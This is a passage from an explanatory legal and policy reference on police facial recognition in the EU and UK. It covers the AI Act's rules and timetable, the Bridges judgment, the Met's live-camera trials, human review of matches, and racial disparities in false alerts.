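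Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. But the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired images and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. A force that filters its photographs by apparent ethnicity before a search could therefore argue that this ban doesn't apply, although discrimination law would still apply.

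The best-known ban is on live facial recognition by the police in public places. Article 5(1)(h) allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of certain serious crimes
- preventing a specific threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a member state must first pass a law permitting the use, and the police need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The Act also bars the police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

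Prior authorisation controls where cameras go and whom the police look for, which a reviewer looking at one alert can't do. It could stop a force from scanning one community's festival without good reason. But the judge approves the operation before there are any alerts, so the officers at the scene still have to catch false matches.

### Oversight duties, and when they begin

Under the EU AI Act, remote face identification and several police tools that assess people are "high-risk". The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that these overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

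The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these rules cover most of what makes human involvement meaningful, but they contain little about how much time overseers should have. A force could buy a well-designed system, train its examiners properly and still give each of them 300 matches to review in a shift. Examiners who are aware of automation bias may also still defer to the system.

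For remote face identification, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, softens this requirement. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system's log to record both verifications.

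In the invented example used earlier, the reviewer missed 20% of group A's false matches and 10% of group B's, which left 10 false matches per 1,000 innocent people in group A and 0.5 in group B. A second, fully independent check with the same miss rates would reduce these to 2 and 0.05. Group A would have one-fifth as many false matches as with one check, but its rate would be 40 times group B's instead of 20 times.

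That is also the optimistic case. Two examiners who look at the same pair of similar faces will tend to make the same mistakes, even though the requirement to work "separately" stops them from conferring, because they have the same evidence. The second examiner then adds much less.

Under Article 14, the police may not need a second person to check a match. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception spares forces with few examiners a delay, but it also removes the check in policing, where a false match can put someone in a cell.

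Article 26(10) sets a separate rule for retrospective searches. To search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, the police must request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must also document each use, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Here too, the police may not base an adverse decision solely on the output.

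But the police don't need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A CCTV still of an unknown thief probably qualifies. So the exception seems to cover the kind of search that led the NYPD to Williams, while the police need authorisation to search footage for someone they have already named. The practical reason for the exception is that detectives run first searches often and early. But the exception also means that no outsider examines the search most likely to bring an innocent lookalike into the case.

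Public authorities must also register their high-risk systems. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, adds that they may not use unregistered ones. But police systems are registered in a section closed to the public, so a suspect can't look up which software picked him out.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

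| Rule | What it demands of a police force | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless a law with safeguards allows them | Now |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No live face identification in public outside the three exceptions; no crime prediction from profiling alone | Now |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Market regulators must take complaints into account | Since 2 August 2026 |
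| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain decisions that rely on a high-risk system | Since 2 August 2026 on paper; effect before December 2027 uncertain |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(10) | Oversight, two-person check, authorisation of some retrospective searches | From 2 December 2027 for new systems |

If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules take effect, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs a face search system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the two-person check.

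The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "support the development" of that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. This duty will matter less for police examiners once the high-risk training rules begin, but until then it is the Act's main rule on their knowledge of AI.

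The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment, the new Article 4a, which lets organisations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. A police force could use this provision to count false matches by ethnic group. However, the article expressly does not oblige organisations to look for bias, and a force that expects an embarrassing result has little reason to do so voluntarily.

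### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that oversees AI products. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that this includes legal persons, so an association can complain without first finding a victim. For police face recognition, the regulator will usually be the data protection authority. That authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several member states had not appointed all the authorities they needed by mid-2026.

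Equality bodies have a more useful power under the amended Article 77 of the EU AI Act, which lets them request documentation that the market regulator holds under the Act. The regulator must obtain it from the maker or the police force where necessary. An equality body could then compare error rates across groups, if the force has recorded them.

Article 86 gives people adversely affected by an individual decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right is broader than Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. A man arrested after an examiner confirmed a match could ask what part the match had played. But EU or national law may create exceptions, and the right doesn't apply where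 another EU law already provides it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical impact, partly because the GDPR's equivalent overshadows it.

The starting date of the Article 86 right is also unclear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list the article among the exceptions to that general date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A force could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A claimant could answer that the Act already lists the relevant systems in an annex, and that lawmakers who wanted to postpone the right would have said so. The wording of the timetable supports the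 claimant, but a court may well find it odd to enforce a right that depends on a category the law hasn't yet brought into effect.

### Britain's 2025 Act

The AI Act doesn't apply to British police. Their rules on automated decisions are in the Data Protection Act 2018, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended with effect from February 2026. Before the change, the police could take a solely automated decision with serious adverse effects only if a law required or authorised it. They can now generally take such decisions, with safeguards.

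The older restriction still applies to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision to arrest someone after a face match would still need a basis in law or the person's explicit consent, which is hard to imagine. The change affects risk scores more. If a score uses only addresses, ages and arrest records, a police force may let software make the decision, even though such data can be a proxy for ethnic origin.

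In that case the force must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. The force can skip these steps where necessary to avoid obstructing an investigation or prejudicing the prevention or detection of crime, among other reasons. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review happens after the decision has taken effect, and the person need not know about the decision or the review.

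The 2025 Act defines "solely" more openly than EU legislation. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. That factor suits risk scores but probably helps less with face matches, because comparing two faces isn't obviously an evaluation of someone's character or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The regulations could require enough time and evidence for each review, or they could count a quick glance as meaningful involvement.

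### The Home Office plan of November 2026

British police have used facial recognition without a statute written for it. They rely on data protection, human rights and equality law, and on common law powers. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread "despite any specific legislation". The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, consulted on a new framework between December 2025 and February 2026.

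On 4 November 2026 the government announced the result in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new law would require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate". The technology would have to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A single watchdog would monitor forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

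The power to seek an injunction is the strongest of these measures. An injunction applies to the police force rather than the examiner, so it avoids the scapegoating that Elish describes. It can also stop a pattern of errors that no single claimant could prove.

The limit on deployments looks weaker. Officers could use the technology only where they believed wanted people could be present, but that is nearly always true in the centre of a large city. The AI Act names the permitted purposes and requires outside authorisation.

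Bias testing measures the software's false positive rate, but not how many false matches the reviewers reject. The announcement mentions the human decision only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision". It doesn't promise a new right to compensation or an explanation for anyone wrongly stopped.

William Webster, who oversees police use of these technologies as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the compliance powers the new body would have, but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice, which safeguards would be in the law rather than the code, and whether the body would have enough resources. Those questions can't be answered until the government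 publishes the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework. The bill had not reached Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

Civil liberties groups had asked for more during the consultation:

- Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* wanted Parliament to prohibit facial recognition in most cases.
- Privacy International listed live recognition, and any use at protests, among the uses to ban.
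- Liberty preferred a model inspired by the AI Act, with a short list of lawful purposes and independent authorisation.
- JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the framework to cover every public body engaged in law enforcement, and tools that profile people as well as those that identify them.

According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the framework will cover other public bodies as well as the police, which is part of what JUSTICE wanted. It will not include the bans that some groups wanted.

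Others worry that strict rules would reduce arrests. The Home Office reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are a benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence of one because the announcement gives no figure for a similar area without cameras. Neither number shows the relevant drawback of the AI Act's approach, which is how many arrests the police would have lost if a judge had needed to approve each deployment.

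Asress Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, proposed a middle course in which police searches of databases that don't belong to law enforcement would need different levels of authorisation depending on the risk. He also recommended a single place for complaints and redress, which would help people who now have to work out which of several bodies handles their problem. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) accepted police use with safeguards but insisted that data protection law "must remain central". If it does, a wrongly identified person may still have at least two regulators to choose between.

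### One false match under both systems

Suppose in December 2026 a detective uses software to compare a CCTV still of an unknown shoplifter with police photographs. The software ranks an innocent man first, an examiner confirms the resemblance, and officers arrest him at work. They release him the next day, when his employer's records show he was on shift during the theft.

In an EU member state, the AI Act would have done almost nothing to prevent this arrest. The ban on live recognition doesn't cover a stored image, and the two-person check doesn't apply yet. Once it does, national law may still waive it, and the detective could probably rely on the exception for initial identification. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive would help only if the examiner and the officers had contributed so little that the arrest was in effect automated. The 2025 Act would help in England only under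 the same condition.

The arrest must still be lawful. In England an officer needs reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a court can consider whether an examiner's opinion about a face provided them. This test concerns the strength of the evidence, so it may help the man more than any rule about automation.

After a police decision, a person in the EU can complain to the data protection authority, ask it to check the force's data on their behalf, and sue for compensation. If they believe the force broke the AI Act, they can also complain under Article 85. In England, a person can complain to the force about its use of their data and then to the Information Commissioner, use the separate police complaints system, or sue. A court can award damages for distress as well as financial loss. A person who suspects discrimination can bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010, which also requires public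 bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The Court of Appeal applied that requirement to live facial recognition in the Bridges case.

Both the directive and the British Act let the police restrict his access to data to protect an investigation, public security or other people's rights. The real shoplifter is still free, so the force might withhold the match report. It may even decline to confirm that it holds one if doing so would harm the investigation. When the data protection authority checks on his behalf, it must tell him that it has checked, but not necessarily what it found. He also can't see the other faces on the candidate list. Some secrecy is reasonable while the police are looking for the thief, but it is harder to justify once the case is over.

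### Where a rubber stamp ends

The force may defend the arrest by saying that a human examiner confirmed the match, but how much that proves depends on what the examiner did.

If the examiner had two seconds, saw only a score and had no power to reject it, the confirmation was a formality. Guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 treats such token involvement as no involvement, and the British test of meaningful involvement should lead to the same result. The SCHUFA judgment also supports this conclusion, because the officers drew strongly on a result that the software had in effect produced alone.

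But suppose the examiner had ten minutes, good training and full authority, studied both faces carefully and got it wrong. That involvement is meaningful by any ordinary standard, so the rules on automated decisions no longer apply. The man loses the rights to contest the decision and have a human intervene, even though he has spent the same night in a cell. A phone call to his employer would have spared him that night, but neither Article 11 nor the 2025 Act requires one.

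Rubber-stamping is also hard to prove. The obvious evidence is a high rate of approving the system's output, as with the banks' near-automatic refusals in the SCHUFA case. If 990 of 1,000 matches are right, an examiner who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, while one who accepts every correct match and catches nine of the ten errors has a rate of 99.1%. A court could hardly tell the two apart. If only 500 of the matches were right, the first examiner would still approve 100%, but the second, still catching nine in ten errors, would approve 55%.

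Approval rates reveal rubber-stamping best when the software is poor. To detect it when the software is good, a force would have to add known non-matches to the examiners' queue without telling them and count how many they approved, separately for each ethnic group. Neither the AI Act's article on human oversight nor the British test of meaningful involvement expressly requires this.

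## Live facial recognition in South Wales and London

With live facial recognition, officers in a van or on the pavement may have only seconds to check a match because the person is walking away, whereas an examiner can take ten minutes over a CCTV still. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began trials in 2016 and South Wales Police in 2017. Both forces told officers not to treat a match as proof of identity. A court judgment, a study by researchers who sat with the operators, and several years of police statistics show how well the human checks worked.

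### From the watchlist to the street

The Court of Appeal judgment *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the force used live facial recognition. Officers built a watchlist for the day, mostly from custody photographs. On 21 December 2017, when they parked a camera van in Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, they loaded three lists. One held a single suspect in a serious crime, another held 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third held 536 people, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. At other events the lists included missing people and people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

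The software scores each passing face against the watchlist and raises an alert if a score reaches the threshold. A low threshold produces more false alerts, while a high one lets more wanted people walk past. Manufacturers usually suggest a value, but most systems let the police change it.

An operator, who in South Wales is a police officer, then compares the two pictures. If the operator thinks they show different people, nothing further happens. Otherwise the operator can alert officers nearby, who may speak to the person or, if there are legal grounds, search or arrest them. The force's procedures, published in November 2018, forbade interventions based on a similarity score alone and required the street officer to establish the person's identity by traditional methods. The street officer has a better chance than the operator of catching an error, because the person can answer questions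 and show documents.

The Queen Street cameras produced ten alerts, eight of which were correct and led to two arrests. The other two were wrong, and officers took no action on one of them. The system immediately deleted the faces that matched nobody. The cameras may have scanned about 500,000 faces over some 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

### The equality duty and the "human failsafe"

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had walked within ten feet of the van in Queen Street, and that the cameras had captured him again outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He objected to the scanning itself rather than to a mistaken stop. The campaign group Liberty supported his case. He lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

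One of those grounds was the public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. It grew out of the 1999 report that found institutional racism in the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Earlier law mostly dealt with discrimination after it had happened. The duty makes public bodies consider in advance how a policy might affect different groups, and take reasonable steps to find out if they don't know. They must keep doing so while the policy runs, and they cannot delegate the task. But the duty governs only the process, so once an authority has considered the effects rigorously, it decides how much weight to give them.

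The Divisional Court had found that South Wales Police met this duty, partly because of what it called a "human failsafe", which required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to decide to act on a match before anyone intervened. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. The duty concerns what a force does to learn about possible bias. Bridges's complaint was that the force had never found out whether its software was biased, and checking individual matches is no substitute for investigating that. People also make mistakes when they identify faces, which is why judges warn juries about eyewitnesses.

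The point about human mistakes depends on how good the operators are, but the others would stand even if operators caught every false match. In the air passenger case, the EU's highest court had treated effective human review as part of the justification for the software, but the English judges did not accept human review as an excuse for a force not to test its software. Even reliable review can leave the software's disparity between groups unchanged.

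### Why the force's own figures could not settle the question

Dominic Edgell, a South Wales Police officer, reviewed 290 alerts from mid-2017 to June 2018, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. "White north European" people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

The judges replied that he knew who had triggered an alert but not who had walked past without triggering one. About three of the 208 false alerts fell on people outside his "white north European" category. That was no more than their share if such people made up 1.5% of the crowd, but three times their share if they made up 0.5%. Nobody could tell which, because the system had deleted the faces that triggered no alert. Deletion protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also rules out the most direct check for bias. A force can still test the software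 on photographs of people whose ethnicity it knows.

The figures for men and women show the same problem. Among women, 82% of alerts were false, compared with 66% among men. Many of the women's false alerts involved two "lambs" on the watchlist, the supplier's term for people whose features are so generic that the software keeps matching them to strangers. But if few wanted women walked past the cameras, most alerts on women would be false even with software that was equally accurate for both sexes.

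An executive from the NEC group, which makes the software, testified that its training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company treated the details as commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that nobody could rule out bias without those details. The judges didn't decide between the two experts. They accepted that the secrecy might be understandable but held that it left the force unable to meet its own duty.

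### What Bridges obtained

The Court of Appeal granted a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's use of the system was not "in accordance with the law", as the right to private life requires. Its data protection assessment was also deficient, and the force had breached the equality duty. The parties had agreed that Bridges needed no other remedy, so he received no compensation and the court did not order the force to stop using the system. Tomlinson (2020), in *Case law: R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

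The practical effect went further than the remedy suggests, because South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition for about three years. The force resumed in April 2023, after a test that it said had found no bias in how it used the technology, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras after report finds 'no risk of bias'* (2023). The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the result depended on certain settings, and argued that the police shouldn't use any technology that could discriminate.

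Bridges succeeded by showing that the force had not checked whether the software treated any group worse; he did not have to prove that it did. This helps claimants, who rarely have figures by ethnic group, because it makes the police responsible for producing them. However, a force that tests its software, finds a disparity, considers it seriously and carries on may well satisfy the public sector equality duty. A claimant would then have to bring an ordinary discrimination claim, which is harder to prove.

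### Inside the Met's control room

The Met ran ten trial deployments between 2016 and February 2019. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, watched the last six from beginning to end, mostly alongside the operators. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, followed each alert from the software to the street. The threshold was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out alerts that came before the teams were ready, and one repeat, there were 42:

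| Place (two days each) | Alerts | Rejected | Accepted, but person lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

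Based on these figures, the officers caught at most 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53%. They reached that rate only if all 16 alerts they rejected were wrong and all four people lost in the crowd were correct matches. The invented example earlier in this reference used a higher rate, 80% or 90%.

Officers did improve with practice. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, and first rejected one midway through the third deployment that Fussey observed. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 alerts. Their briefings may have slowed this learning. Officers heard that human judgement was critical, but one briefing also described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

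### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to stop a person unless there was a reason not to. Much of this presumption came from how the Metropolitan Police had organised the work.

In Stratford, officers stood under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a matched person reached them within seconds of the alert. Moving the officers further back would have given the operators more time but made it easier to lose people in the crowd. To save time, operators sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the pictures. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the operators went on to reject the match. On the last day in Romford, the team adopted a policy of intervening whenever the operators disagreed.

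Handheld devices made the problem worse in Romford. Street officers received alerts on their phones at the same time as the control room, along with possible matches that scored below the threshold. The Met intended this partly as a second check on the control room operators. But the street officers never turned down a stop that the operators wanted, and they often made stops that the operators had decided against. On the last day, the street officers made the final decision at least five times and were right twice.

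In one of the three mistakes, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. Fussey saw that the boy was distressed and clearly intimidated. Control room staff later judged the match not credible.

A second reviewer reduces mistaken stops only if both reviewers must agree before anyone acts. Suppose two reviewers work independently and each accepts 20% of false alerts. If both must accept, 4% of false alerts lead to a stop. If either can order a stop, 36% do, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. The arrangement in Romford was close to letting either reviewer order a stop. It did catch a wanted person whose match the control room had rejected, but requiring two people to take part in a decision is not a safeguard unless the rule also specifies what happens when they disagree.

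Some errors occurred even though the software and the operators had recognised the right face. One of the eight correct matches in the table was a person whose case the courts had already dealt with and whom the police no longer wanted. Only an up-to-date watchlist would have prevented that stop.

The study's tables list the score and outcome of each alert in Soho and Romford but not the ethnicity of the people involved. They show that the human check missed many errors, but not whether it missed more for some ethnic groups than for others.

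### Where the later improvement came from

POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and led to 962 arrests. According to South West Londoner, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

Better software probably explains part of this, and a higher threshold another part. The figures POST reports are for a threshold of 0.6. Fussey and Murray's Essex data include scores for 37 alerts in Soho and Romford, 28 of them below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have removed those 28, including two of the eight correct matches and the alert on the schoolboy, who scored 0.56. Of the nine left, six were correct, one led to a wrong stop, and officers rejected the other two. Scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable, so this doesn't show what changed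 at the Met. But in those deployments, a small adjustment to the threshold would have prevented more wrong stops than the officers' judgement did.

There is less sign that human review improved. The system falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers did not stop four of them, and Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke briefly to the other six. Operators therefore caught at most four of the ten errors. Ten cases are too few to establish how often operators catch errors, but there are reasons to expect a low rate. A higher threshold filters out weaker resemblances, so the remaining false alerts show people who look very much like someone on the watchlist. Operators also see about 207 correct alerts for every false one, which gives them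 little practice at rejecting alerts.

Fewer than half of the 2,067 correct alerts led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) emphasises the arrests, over a quarter of which involved violence against women and girls. Both accounts can be true, because a watchlist can include people whom the police want to find for other reasons. The accuracy of the software does not show whether all of these people should be on the watchlist.

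### What the rate among all faces leaves out

POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, or ten of more than three million faces scanned. As in Radiya-Dixit's imagined crowd, a low rate among passers-by is a poor guide to whether someone officers have already stopped was wrongly matched. The share of alerts that are wrong is the relevant measure for that person.

The early figures from South Wales show that most alerts can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Edgell counted 208 false alerts in about a year, which was 72% of all alerts. If the cameras scanned even half of the estimated 500,000 faces in that time, the false positive rate was below 0.1%.

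As with air passengers, that share also depends on how rare the wanted people are. Suppose the Met moved its cameras to places where only ten of three million passers-by were on the list, and the software found all ten. At the same false positive rate, it would also produce ten false alerts, so a person stopped there would have an even chance of being the wrong one. The Met's figure of one false alert in about 208 therefore describes its deployments that year and may not hold for the same software elsewhere.

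Even in London, the figure is only a starting point for officers, because it is an average over all alerts and does not reflect what they learn once they speak to someone. If a man produces a bank card, a work pass and a driving licence in another name, the chance that the system has confused him with someone else is much higher than one in 208.

### Who the false alerts fell on

BBC News reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. As in Bridges, the size of the disparity depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned. If a fifth of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, their rate of false alerts was 16 times everyone else's. If half did, their rate was four times as high.

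Chance could explain some of the difference, since there were only ten false alerts that year. If the system treated everyone alike and half the crowd was Black, the probability of at least eight of the ten falling on Black people would be about 1 in 18. If a fifth of the crowd was Black, it would be about 1 in 13,000. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only if the cameras were used mostly in places with a large Black population.

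Police choose both the camera locations and the make-up of the watchlist, and either could produce racial disparities in matches. Software tends to confuse people who look alike, so a list with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances to match someone. Biased software could also produce disparities. Each cause would need a different correction: new locations, a different list, or a new threshold or product. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its own cameras after a study found them significantly more likely to identify Black people.

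Eight people in a year is a small number, but these errors remained after the threshold had removed most of the others. To see whether human review narrowed or widened the gap, the Met would have to compare the ethnicity of the six people officers stopped with that of the four they didn't.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

The Met reported that nobody was arrested after a false alert that year. This leaves out people who were stopped but not arrested, and such stops can be serious. In February 2024 the force's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to a person on a watchlist. According to South West Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents.

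Thompson gave the officers evidence that did not depend on his face, which an operator in a van never has, and it should have ended the stop. Continuing to press him fits the definition of automation bias, although officers do sometimes meet people with false papers. Procedure can add to the pressure. In the earlier Romford trials, officers could arrest a matched person who refused to give fingerprints in the street and take them to a police station for more checks. Someone wrongly flagged could therefore be detained for declining to prove that the match was wrong.

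Thompson told Big Brother Watch that he brought a legal challenge "because I don't want this to happen to other people", and that the technology "needs to be stopped". Like Bridges, he wanted to change what the police do. A person wrongly detained can also sue for compensation, but being held in the street for half an hour is unlikely to bring much money, and few people would sue a police force for it. A ruling against the policy would also help people who never sue.

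### Fixed cameras in Croydon

The 173 arrests in Croydon that the Home Office cites came from a pilot the Met began in October 2025. It mounted fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture, and staff monitored them remotely while officers waited nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months, and that one of those arrested, a registered sex offender, later received a two-year prison sentence. The pilot led to about one arrest per 2,700 people, a slightly higher rate than the Met's figure of about one per 3,100 across London in 2024–25.

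The force plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. SC Media's account gives the number of arrests but not the number of false alerts or the ethnicity of the people involved, so it can't show whether the operators' checks worked. The missing figures matter more for fixed cameras because they scan local residents every time they pass, while a van scans only whoever is there that day. People who live near the cameras therefore face a greater risk of repeated false alerts if they resemble someone on the watchlist.

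### When an officer chooses the face

Live facial recognition cameras scan everyone in view, and officers then decide what to do about a match. In officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer first chooses a person to photograph with a phone, and the software compares the picture with police databases. POST describes its main purpose as identifying people who cannot or will not say who they are. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy Document for the Overt Use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition* says that the technology helps to find wanted people and protect the vulnerable.

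In 2025 South Wales officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way, including two children under ten. Big Brother Watch obtained the figures through a freedom of information request and The Guardian published them, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested. Someone from an ethnic minority was therefore about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned relative to population, and about two and a half times as likely relative to arrests.

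About 65 of the people scanned were from minorities, when the share of arrests would predict 30, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. But the comparison cannot show that officers chose people because of their ethnicity, since neither benchmark describes the people officers had reason to scan. The force covers Cardiff and Swansea as well as smaller places. If officers made most scans in a city centre where, say, 20% of the people they dealt with were from minorities, 24% would not be surprising. The scans also had different purposes. More than half concerned people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. About one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and about once a fortnight officers used the app to identify someone who had died.

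Using arrests as a benchmark can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding part of the problem if officers already arrest people from minorities too readily. Aliya Mohammed, who runs the Cardiff group Race Equality First, warned that if bias influences who is stopped and scanned, "technology can reinforce and even amplify inequality".

A final decision requirement is little protection here. It makes an officer check what the software produces, but the officer has already decided whose face to submit. Even perfectly accurate software would not change the disparity in scans. A rule on when an officer may take the picture, along with a record of the reason, might help. South Wales Police acknowledged that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality", said that supervisors scrutinise each use, and promised to keep reviewing its approach with independent advisers. After Bridges,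 the force has to do something like this, because the equality duty continues for as long as the policy does. A review might change future practice, but it provides no remedy for people whom officers have already scanned.

The outcomes of the scans could be more informative than the totals. Where the software found a match, an arrest followed in 48% of cases and no further action in a third. If scans of minority suspects led to arrest less often than scans of white suspects, officers were probably scanning minority suspects on weaker grounds. Equal arrest rates would not rule this out, because the databases include custody photographs, so a scan made on a hunch is more likely to find a match if the person belongs to a group that the police arrest more often.

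The question now arises on a larger scale in London. In November 2026 the Met gave the technology to 100 officers, according to a Big Brother Watch (2026) statement criticising scans without consent. The trial will last six months (Privacy International, 2026). If the Met records the reason, location and result of every scan along with the person's ethnicity, it can make the comparison that the Welsh totals don't allow.

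## Searches of the UK police photo database

UK police can also compare a face from a CCTV still or phone video with a shared database of custody photographs of people they have detained. This is retrospective facial recognition, the kind of search that led the NYPD to Trevis Williams. The person it picks out may be at home in another city, unaware that the police are looking at their photograph, whereas someone picked out by a live camera can at least show an officer a driving licence.

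In December 2025 the Home Office published tests in which the search software returned wrong faces far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. The police kept using it, arguing that the public was safe because trained people check every result. In November 2026 inspectors reported on how well those checks worked.

### From a CCTV still to a suspect

The Police National Database combines records from forces across the UK. An inquiry recommended a national intelligence system after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002. The database went live in 2011, and face searching was added in 2013. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, users run around 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs, using software from Cognitec.

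A detective who wants to identify someone sends a picture, called the probe image, to a trained operator. Software scores its similarity to the stored photographs and returns a list of candidates. The length of the list depends on how many faces the police ask for and on the minimum score required. The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If the operator thinks one of them is the same person, the photograph goes to the investigating officer, who compares the faces again and considers the other evidence in the case.

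The results count as intelligence, not evidence, so officers must "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry" before they act on a match. Two people must also compare the faces, so the rules require more than a final human decision.

### What the laboratory measured

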